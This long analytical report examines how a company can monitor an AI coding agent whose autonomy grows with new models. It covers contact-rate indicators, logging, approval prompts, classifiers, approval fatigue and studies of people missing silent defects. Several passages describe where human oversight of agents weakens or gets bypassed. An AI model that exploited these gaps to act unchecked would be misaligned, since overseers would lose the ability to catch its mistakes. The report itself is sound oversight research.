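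The second indicator is needed because an average can hide a few very long stretches. If 995 stretches average 17 actions and five run for 600, the overall average is still about 20. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, the longest 0.1% of turns grew while the median barely changed. If the original model has a constant 5% chance of contact per action, one stretch in a thousand will exceed about 135 actions, so a threshold of 150 leaves a small margin. If contact occurs every 60 actions on average, the same calculation gives about 410.

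Job size can give an earlier warning than either, because the maintainer estimates it before the agent starts. Counting changed lines of code afterwards would be easier, but the count would depend partly on how much code a model tends to write.

For the fourth indicator, the company has to decide which actions are irreversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transactions, sent messages, and deleted or overwritten data as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Irreversible actions are probably rare. In a sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. With so few, one action can sharply change the percentage, so the table also limits the number of irreversible actions.

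A dormant permission may be hard to recognize when it is part of a broader one. An agent that may run any Python program might use that permission every day, so it doesn't look dormant even if the agent has never written a program that queries the customer database. The company should therefore list the systems the agent reaches and the effects it can have there, as well as the rules that let it run commands.

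Each response in the table combines an immediate restriction with a review of the argument. Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses for vehicles, from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet. They also propose indicators that show whether the other indicators are adequate. For example, if a serious mistake reached the maintenance company's customers while all five indicators stayed within bounds, the company would know that its list was missing something.

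The company also has to decide who collects the data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that monitoring must run independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports. Here the scaffold can log the contacts and actions. It should record the model version with each one, just as UL 4600 requires manufacturers to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it.

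Someone also has to check that the logging works. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes automatic checks on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a new model or new permissions. The checks cover operational failures, such as a tool that no longer responds. A similar check could detect that a contact log had stopped recording. Otherwise, the missing entries might be mistaken for a sign that the agent had stopped contacting people.

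### Why raw contact counts mislead

The weekly number of contacts between the agent and its maintainers is easy to count and explain, but it can rise while the number of contacts per action falls. Suppose the agent took 2,000 actions a week with the old model and had 100 contacts with maintainers. The new model is faster and the maintainers give it more to do, so it takes 12,000 actions a week and has 200 contacts. The rate has fallen from 5 contacts per 100 actions to about 1.7, but a manager who looks only at the weekly number would see it double and might conclude that people are watching the agent more closely.

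A count can also raise a false alarm. In a holiday week with 400 actions and 20 contacts, the count is down by 80%, but the maintainers still see the work once every 20 actions, as before. To avoid both errors, Denney and Pai include a third element in an indicator, exposure, which is the amount of time or number of events over which engineers measure it. An aviation regulator, for example, would limit runway accidents per million taxi operations, because a busy airport will have more accidents than a quiet one.

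The company should measure contacts per action, because its premise is about actions. Contacts per hour would fall if the agent merely waited longer for slow tests, and contacts per job would rise if the jobs got bigger.

The overall contact rate can match the one assumed in the safety case even when the rate differs between kinds of work. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions on small jobs, with 400 contacts, and 5,000 on large jobs, with 100. The overall rate is the assumed 5 contacts per 100 actions, but the rate on large jobs is only 2 per 100. If the company records the size of each job, it can calculate the rates separately.

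For irreversible actions, the number that go unreviewed matters as well as the share. If the agent took 50 irreversible actions in a month and two went unreviewed, the share was 4%. If it later takes 500 in a month and ten go unreviewed, the share has halved to 2%, but there are five times as many chances of permanent damage. The share shows how closely people supervise a typical action, but the company's total losses also depend on how many actions the agent takes.

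### Acting before the damage is done

The main objection is that the agent has already acted by the time its behavior crosses a threshold. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point about vehicles, where the response to a violation may come too late to prevent a loss. A company that reassesses when it installs a new model can do so before the model starts work. If the maintenance company waits for the logs, the new model will already have worked for long stretches that nobody has shown to be safe.

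The objection applies to some of the five indicators more than others. The company can check the size of a job before handing it over, and the scaffold can hold the first use of a dormant permission until a maintainer approves it. Contact rates and long stretches can be measured only after the agent has worked. They can still provide a warning before any harm occurs, because a long stretch usually consists of ordinary, correct work. How quickly and reliably they would do so is a separate question.

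The company can also limit its use of the new model until the indicators have enough data. It could run the new model on a random 5% of its jobs and keep the old model on the rest. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, the new model would take about 500. Those actions would produce about 25 contacts at the old rate, but only about eight at a rate of one contact every 60 actions. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so after one week the company could redo its oversight argument before giving the new model the other 95% of the work.

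During the trial, the scaffold could require approval for every irreversible action, so that the company could undo most mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similarly cautious, graduated rollout, modeled on clinical trials, for studying AI's effects on mental health. For agents in general, they recommend relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. The trial would give the company evidence for deciding whether to relax them, a decision it would otherwise make by default.

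A small trial of about eight stretches has too few to show how long the longest 0.1% will be. Maintainers may also watch an unfamiliar model more closely than they will six months later, so the trial may overstate how often they will see its work. If their jobs grow while the model stays the same, the company has no release to limit, but it can still detect the change through its estimates of job size.

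The company can also run such a trial only if it has pinned the old version, because a new model behind an alias may take over all the work at once. So even a behavior-based trigger works better if the company treats the model as a setting.

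## How much of the observed growth comes from the model

When a company should reassess its agents depends partly on what makes their autonomy grow. If new models cause nearly all of the growth, the company can reassess mostly when the model changes. But if much of the growth comes from people giving the same model bigger jobs and watching it less, a company that reassesses only at each new release will miss it.

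A new model can directly lengthen the time an agent works unattended by making fewer mistakes or asking fewer questions on the jobs people already give it. It can also do so indirectly, if people see how well it works and give it larger jobs months later. The new model causes both effects. But autonomy can also grow without a new model, as people come to trust the one they have and developers improve the scaffold. A study that only compares autonomy at the start and end of a period can't separate these causes.

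### Nine models in one scaffold

The direct effect is easiest to see when researchers change only the model. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models in one scaffold, with the same tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. Its 138 tasks are grouped into 32 scenarios, such as building a board game or researching a company. Each scenario has up to five tasks, which get harder and build on one another.

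If an agent's work scored below 60% on a task, another model acted as the user and told the agent which requirements it had missed and why. The agent then tried again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The researchers treat a low number of attempts as a sign of autonomy.

| Model | Score | Attempts per task | Rounds of tool use per scenario | Rounds of tool use per attempt (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
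| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 1.46 | 89 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 1.54 | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 1.46 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 1.49 | 64 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.3% | 1.55 | 37 | 6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 38.6% | 1.54 | 105 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34.2% | 1.79 | 65 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.6% | 1.63 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 27.0% | 1.79 | 21 | 3 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how long the agent works unattended, measured in tool use. It is the tool use in a scenario divided by the number of attempts that an average scenario of 4.3 tasks would need, because the simulated user looks at the work after each attempt.

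With identical settings, the longest of these stretches between contacts is about five times the shortest, so changing only the model can make a large difference. But the length of the stretches doesn't closely follow the models' scores. GLM-4.6 had the longest stretch but only the sixth-highest score, while Opus 4.5 had the second-highest score and one of the shorter stretches. The number of attempts hardly varied among the top six models, although their scores ranged from 39% to 57%.

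A long stretch can also mean that a model works inefficiently. GLM-4.6 took almost three times as many rounds of tool use as Opus 4.5 and got less done. In the maintenance example, the stronger model worked longer because it failed less often and asked fewer questions, but a log of stretch lengths would look the same if it had taken more steps to do the same job.

The models also differed in how much they gained from feedback. Allowing a second round raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28% to 53% but left DeepSeek V3.2's at 9%. A second contact with a person may therefore improve one model's work but not another's.

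Most of the models in this comparison come from rival developers, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a developer upgrades a model to its successor. The models are also about a year old. METR's trend is better evidence that successive models can do more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of task models can finish doubled about every seven months up to 2025, and it has doubled faster since. But METR chooses a scaffold for each model, and nobody answers the agent's questions or interrupts it during the tests.

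### When the scaffold changes too

Li and colleagues also ran six models on ten of the scenarios in three scaffolds: their own and the agent development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
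| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 scored 24 points higher in Anthropic's kit than in OpenAI's, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the researchers' own scaffold. But Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same in all three setups.

The scaffold can even change which model performs better. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.5 would have lowered the score by about 7 points in the researchers' scaffold and raised it by about 18 in Anthropic's kit.

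Differences between the models' averages across the scaffolds account for about 58% of the variation in these 18 scores. Differences between the scaffolds' averages across the models account for 13%, and the remaining 29% depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. If the table included only GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the shares would be 36%, 12% and 52%.

The share of an agent's performance that comes from the model depends on which models are compared. It is larger when the comparison includes both weak and strong models, and smaller when a company is choosing among several good ones. The share attributed to pairings of model and scaffold also includes chance, because the table has only one score for each pairing. The ten scenarios are also not typical of the whole benchmark. In the same scaffold, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50% on these ten but 34% on all 32.

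The maintenance company's scaffold doesn't change, so it can't explain any growth by itself. But the new model might fit that scaffold much better or worse than the old one did. A benchmark run in another scaffold could then even show an improvement where the company would see a decline, or the reverse.

### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

Benchmarks leave out people's habits, which matter a great deal in everyday use. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) uses 200,000 transcripts to compare how the company's staff used Claude Code in February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions the agent took without human intervention in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

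The staff's work changed over the same six months. Its average difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (expert work lasting weeks or months). The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%.

The chance of contact per action probably fell. If it had stayed the same, larger jobs could still have produced longer chains, but the number of human turns should have risen too. Instead, the number of turns fell by a third, although agents tend to ask more questions on harder work. Anthropic didn't give the total number of actions per transcript, which would have shown whether the chance of contact fell.

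The cause of the fall is harder to determine. By August the staff had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but they had also spent six more months learning to use the tool. In interviews, many described starting with simple tasks and delegating harder ones over time. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first and eventually for the daily commute. Anthropic had no comparison group that kept using the February model, so its figures can't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from growing trust.

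In its February 2026 study, Anthropic also reported that its staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the hardest of four task categories doubled. Anthropic used Claude to assess how hard each task was and whether the agent succeeded.

The rise in success makes it unlikely that people were neglecting an agent that still needed help. Better models could explain the rise, but so could clearer instructions or an improved scaffold. The intervention figure is an average per session, so it could have fallen partly because sessions involved fewer actions.

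The two sets of staff figures measure different things, so they don't form a single decline from 6.2 in February to 3.3 in December. For August, the first study gives 4.1 human turns per transcript and the second gives 5.4 interventions per session.

### The longest turns in Claude Code

Among all Claude Code users, the growth was almost entirely in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable.

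Better models didn't lengthen every kind of work. Many turns are probably short because the person asked for something small, and an agent that answers a question in 40 seconds doesn't need to run longer. Anthropic also points out that rapid growth in users would hold most of these figures steady, since new users give the agent less freedom.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. People may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

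New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users work as before. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the existing users' turns lasts more than 45 minutes and two in 1,000 last more than 35. If newcomers double the number of turns but have none longer than 35 minutes, the 99.9th percentile falls from 45 minutes to 35. It could rise if many casual users left. A company that tracks its longest turns should therefore check whether the same people are using the agent.

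### Why a smooth rise can still come from new models

Anthropic argues that better models alone don't explain the growth, mainly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined autonomy, it says, each release should have produced a sharp jump. Anthropic suggests a mixture of causes, including experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

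Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, read the same chart a little differently. It said the longest turns got shorter when the number of users jumped, then rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. That rebound would be weak evidence of a model effect, because it happened only once and while the users were changing quickly.

The smooth rise is good evidence against a new model having a large, immediate effect on the longest turns. If the model made far fewer mistakes on the jobs people were already giving it, turns on those jobs should have lengthened as soon as people switched. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week but not over three months.

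A delayed effect could look very different. Suppose users' longest turns last 25 minutes, and a new model makes turns of 50 minutes worthwhile. Users are cautious, however, and close half of the remaining gap every four weeks. After t weeks, the length of the longest turns in minutes is

A(t) = 50 − 25 × (1/2)^(t/4)

They would last 37.5 minutes after four weeks, about 44 after eight and about 47 after twelve. The new model would have caused the whole rise without a jump on the day of its release. This is close to the growth that Anthropic observed, though the match may be a coincidence.

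The gain from a stronger model will probably be delayed. As the maintenance example showed, most of it appears only after people start giving the model longer jobs, and people may take months to do that.

Analysts could look for a delayed effect in changes of slope instead of jumps, since growth in the example is fastest just after the release and then slows. Those changes might be hard to find if users switch models on different days, or if the next model arrives before they have got used to the last one. Growing trust in an unchanged model could also produce much the same curve, so analysts can't distinguish the two explanations from a smooth rise alone.

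In choosing what should trigger a reassessment, the delay between a model's release and the growth may matter more than what caused the growth. Even if new models ultimately caused all of it, a company that reassessed only on release day would check before most of it had happened.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang," meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, autonomy could keep growing for some time without new models, as people make more use of what existing ones can do.

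One of Anthropic's reasons is a comparison with METR's tests. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes, and the median was far shorter.

Anthropic says that time horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable, since a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a five-hour task in an hour. The longest turns in Claude Code would then be quite close to the time horizon, the task length at which the agent fails half the time. The short median turn is also poor evidence of unused capability if people mostly have small jobs to give.

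The size of the overhang also depends on how capability is measured. If models can handle far less real work than METR's chart suggests, as Naam estimated, people would have good reason not to give them more of it, and much of the apparent overhang would disappear.

Anthropic's other reason is that its staff intervened less while getting better results, which suggests that they could safely intervene somewhat less. But the staff may have had better models by December than in August, so the change doesn't establish that the August models could already have worked with less help than they got.

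An overhang probably exists for at least some users, especially new ones who check every step of easy work. The evidence doesn't show how large it is, and it could well be small for the people who already run the longest turns.

### What the user's expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the user matters. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, how well the user seemed to understand the task. The rating was specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

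The agent took about five actions after a typical instruction from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. It took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do.

Experts may do different kinds of work or use different models, so Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After the adjustment, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

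This is fairly strong evidence that a user's knowledge affects how much the agent does between instructions, but much weaker evidence that the model has little effect. The 9% figure is the difference that remains after adjusting for model family. Adjusting for the month also removes some of the effect of new releases, because a release that reached everyone in the same month would raise the average for both novices and experts.

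This kind of expertise also can't easily explain growth over time. At 9% per step, doubling the number of actions per instruction would take about eight steps, and the scale has only four. The average user would have had to become far more expert within a few months. Users' trust in the tool may grow much faster than their knowledge of the work, but the expertise rating doesn't measure trust.

The rating also depends partly on the model, because one of the signs of expertise it used was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, even an expert has less to correct, so the same person may look less expert.

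The work also changed during the study. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Better models could have led people to attempt more valuable work. If so, the adjustment for task value would remove part of the model's indirect effect.

### Unaided success at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring unattended work that succeeds. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, looked at the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents and grouped them by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention. These results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

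In November, OpenAI reported that agents were completing more tasks without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

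Such a change could have a large effect, because agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work. If watching training runs went from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 52%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either kind.

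The example is artificial, but the direction is plausible. According to OpenAI's September report, monitoring runs was one of the uses that had grown notably since January. Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents could finish and stopped giving them the others.

Other changes could have hidden some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If OpenAI's researchers were also choosing harder tasks within each length group, the success figures would understate how much the agents had improved.

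A shift in the mix of tasks would have to be very large to double the success rate in both groups within seven months, so better models or scaffolds probably explain a good part of the rise. But OpenAI's data can't separate the two, and the company listed changes to its agents' scaffolds among the possible reasons researchers' use of AI had increased.

People with access to the same company's models also use them very differently. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Spending isn't a measure of autonomy, since it also depends on how many agents someone runs and which models they choose. Still, the gap suggests that access to a better model doesn't by itself determine how much work people give it.

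### A controlled upgrade experiment

None of these field studies held settings, users and tasks constant. Claude Code users could change their approval settings while Anthropic was improving the product. In Johnston and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of Codex users used "skills," which are shared instructions for complex workflows. Adding a skill changes the agent's prompt, which is a setting.

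The maintenance company could measure the direct effect better by randomly assigning jobs to the old and new models. The trial described earlier, which gives the new model 5% of jobs, is a small version of this. The company would pin both models and freeze the scaffold, prompt, permissions and approval rules. Maintainers would write each job before the software chose a model at random, so they couldn't give the better model bigger jobs. The company would hide the model's name and compare contacts per 100 actions.

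This part wouldn't take long. Suppose the old model has 5 contacts per 100 actions and the new one has 3.5. If contacts were independent of one another, the company would need about 3,000 actions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Contacts tend to cluster in difficult jobs, so it might need several times as many. At 10,000 actions a week, collecting them would still take only a few weeks.

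Measuring the indirect effect takes a longer experiment, because people need time to get used to the model. The company would randomly assign each maintainer, rather than each job, to the old or the new model for six months and let maintainers choose how much work to hand over. The group with the old model would show how much autonomy grows without an upgrade. The difference between the groups at the end would show how much the new model added, including through the larger jobs that people came to trust it with.

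The results might look like this, with illustrative numbers for the average stretch between contacts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, on comparable jobs | 20 actions | 28 actions |
| After six months, with a free choice of jobs | 30 actions | 60 actions |

With the old model, growing trust and other changes made the stretch 1.5 times as long. The new model made it 1.4 times as long at the start, but twice as long after six months. The company went from 20 actions to 60, but a test on the first day would have shown only a rise from 20 to 28. Someone who compared only the 20 and the 60 could have credited the whole rise to the model.

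The longer experiment needs many more people than a typical maintenance team has. If maintainers usually differ by a factor of about 1.6 in how long they let the agent work, the company would need around ten people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that time, and around 35 in each to detect a 1.4-fold increase. The two groups would also have to avoid sharing the agents or copying each other's habits.

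A model developer could run this comparison far more easily, since some providers already test updates on randomly chosen users, as Schnurr noted. A provider could keep some willing customers on the old model for six months and compare them with customers on the new one across thousands of workplaces. It would have to include customers who gave up on the new model, because leaving them out would make the new model look better than it was.

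The developer can answer the maintenance company's question with a frozen scaffold, but that scaffold may put the new model at a disadvantage. To measure this disadvantage, the developer could add a third group that uses the new model in a scaffold adapted to it. Opus 4.5's scores in its three scaffolds suggest that this group could behave quite differently from the second group.

Maintainers with the better model would probably ask for looser approval rules before the six months ended. The company should record those requests but refuse them until the experiment is over. If it granted them, the two groups would differ in settings as well as model, and the company would again be unable to tell which change had caused the growth.

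## Whether fewer human contacts mean weaker oversight

The maintenance company could run that experiment and learn how much of the growth came from the new model, but it might still not know whether its agent had become less safe. Contacts take up people's time, and a company would be right to drop any that didn't protect against anything. A trigger based on contacts makes sense only if some of the lost contacts would have caught a mistake.

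### Contacts that repair and contacts that check

A repairing contact happens because the agent's work has stalled or visibly gone wrong, as when a maintainer supplies a missing password, explains a vague bug report or sorts out a failed test. A checking contact gives a person the chance to catch a mistake that the agent and the tests have missed, so it is worth having even when everything looks fine.

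When Claude Code stops to ask for credentials or test results, it mostly needs the user to supply something it lacks. Its requests for approval at least give the user an opportunity to check what it is doing.

In the earlier example, the maintenance company's human contacts fell from 5 to 1 per 100 actions. Most of the lost contacts were repairs, which people make less often if the new model breaks fewer tests. Failures and questions accounted for 3.7 of the four lost contacts, and interruptions by a maintainer for only 0.3.

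But a repair can also serve as a check. A maintainer who comes to fix a failed test may read the surrounding code and notice a second mistake. One who only supplies a password probably won't, although both are recorded in the company's log as having seen the work. When the agent's work needs fewer repairs, maintainers make fewer of these incidental checks, which is a loss only if nobody else reviews the code.

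### From approving steps to watching the work

People may also be supervising differently rather than less. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code let it take every action without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

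According to Anthropic, beginners rarely need to interrupt the agent because they approve each action in advance. The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

For this reason Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because it expects such a requirement to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." It wants them to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

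The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it appears, because it is measured per turn and experienced users' turns may contain more actions. If a new user's turn contained five actions and an experienced user's contained 12, interruptions on 5% and 9% of turns would mean 1 per 100 actions for the new user and 0.75 for the experienced one. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that its default settings steer beginners toward approving. But the figures don't capture all watching, because someone who reads along and finds nothing to object to never interrupts.

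Interviews suggest that developers may do little oversight while an agent is working. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result. How carefully they oversaw an agent depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

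Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip watching the agent because they had split the work into small pieces they could test separately. If so, the habit becomes riskier as models improve. People who hand over a whole service instead of one component may still not watch, even though they no longer have small pieces to test separately.

Human involvement also appears to be lowest on the hardest work. Anthropic studied agents that customers had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The share of actions with no human involvement was therefore about two and a half times as large on the complex tasks.

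Both percentages are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that the model Anthropic used to classify the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none but almost never missed it. Still, a customer may review the finished work in a way Anthropic can't see. Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference, and neither implies that complex tasks need less checking. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

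### What permission prompts catch

An approval prompt is a human contact designed for checking the agent's actions. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code could mean that users are careless or that 97% of the requests deserve approval. To find out whether users would notice a bad request, someone has to include one on purpose.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

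The company's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped to 89.6%, while adding a prompt at every step. For this kind of contact, replacing frequent human approval with the classifier could make an agent safer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code. Anthropic's data from real use are also consistent with it. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other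 ways.

Many users had already stopped answering prompts before the classifier became the default. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. For those users, a log with no approvals would mean that the agent's actions had really gone unchecked.

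Other products have also moved the check from a person to software. Cursor reports that a similar automatic reviewer for its coding agent blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The reviewer first sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer approach. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. A company that switched to such a product would have far fewer human contacts with the same model, and its protection might improve.

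However, the classifiers only look for a particular kind of mistake. Claude Code's classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A bug fix that silently gives customers the wrong refund is none of these, so the maintenance company would still need someone to check that the agent's work is correct. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

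People also seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with about 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but users are evidently reading the plans. A company that replaced 50 permission prompts with one discussion of a plan might get more oversight.

### Older research on supervising automation

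In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation." The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practices the work or follows what is going on. The operator is then least prepared to take over when the system most needs it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

Divided attention is part of the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people become complacent when they handle several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Agents encourage people to work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed, though the engineer goes back to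 reviewing the agent's work individually when it affects other teams.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues studied how much the degree of automation matters. They combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

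| As automation increased | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance when it failed and a person took over | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload people reported | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation therefore went with better results in routine operation and worse results after a breakdown. Tau measures how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how far they moved, so a company can't use these figures to estimate how much worse its maintainers would do. Results after a breakdown were most likely to worsen when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. An AI agent already chooses actions and carries them out, whichever model it runs.

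The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Many of the experiments tested whether people could resume a task by hand when the automation broke down completely, whereas a maintainer more often has to notice that an agent which seems to be working fine has done something wrong. That could well be harder, because the failure isn't obvious.

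Keeping one important decision for a person may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The maintenance company's approval before each release resembles this arrangement.

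Skill may fade more slowly than attention, but it is harder to restore. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that extended use of AI weakens critical thinking and professional skill, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They want companies to rotate the people who supervise agents and keep them practicing the underlying work. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI, so it offers little basis for estimating how fast a maintainer's skill would fade. If the effect is real, a log of contacts wouldn't show it, because the same maintainer could look at the work just as often while understanding less of it each year.

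### Experiments with people who check agents

Recent experiments have tested how well people check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and on the last two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

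Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But only 35 attempts included a targeted check that produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognize what it meant. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would.

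Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. This complicates the idea that experienced users can safely approve fewer actions manually because they have learned when to step in. They may well have learned to recognize when an agent is stuck, but that is a different ability from noticing that finished work is wrong.

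Dissanayake and colleagues also found a possible link between repairing and checking. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to those 11 attempts, so the difference is suggestive at best.

A better model could weaken even the checks that remain if maintainers become less vigilant when mistakes are rare. The maintenance company's old model broke tests often enough that maintainers stayed suspicious of its changes. The new one rarely breaks them, which saves repairs, but a maintainer who has seen 30 good changes in a row may read the next one less carefully.

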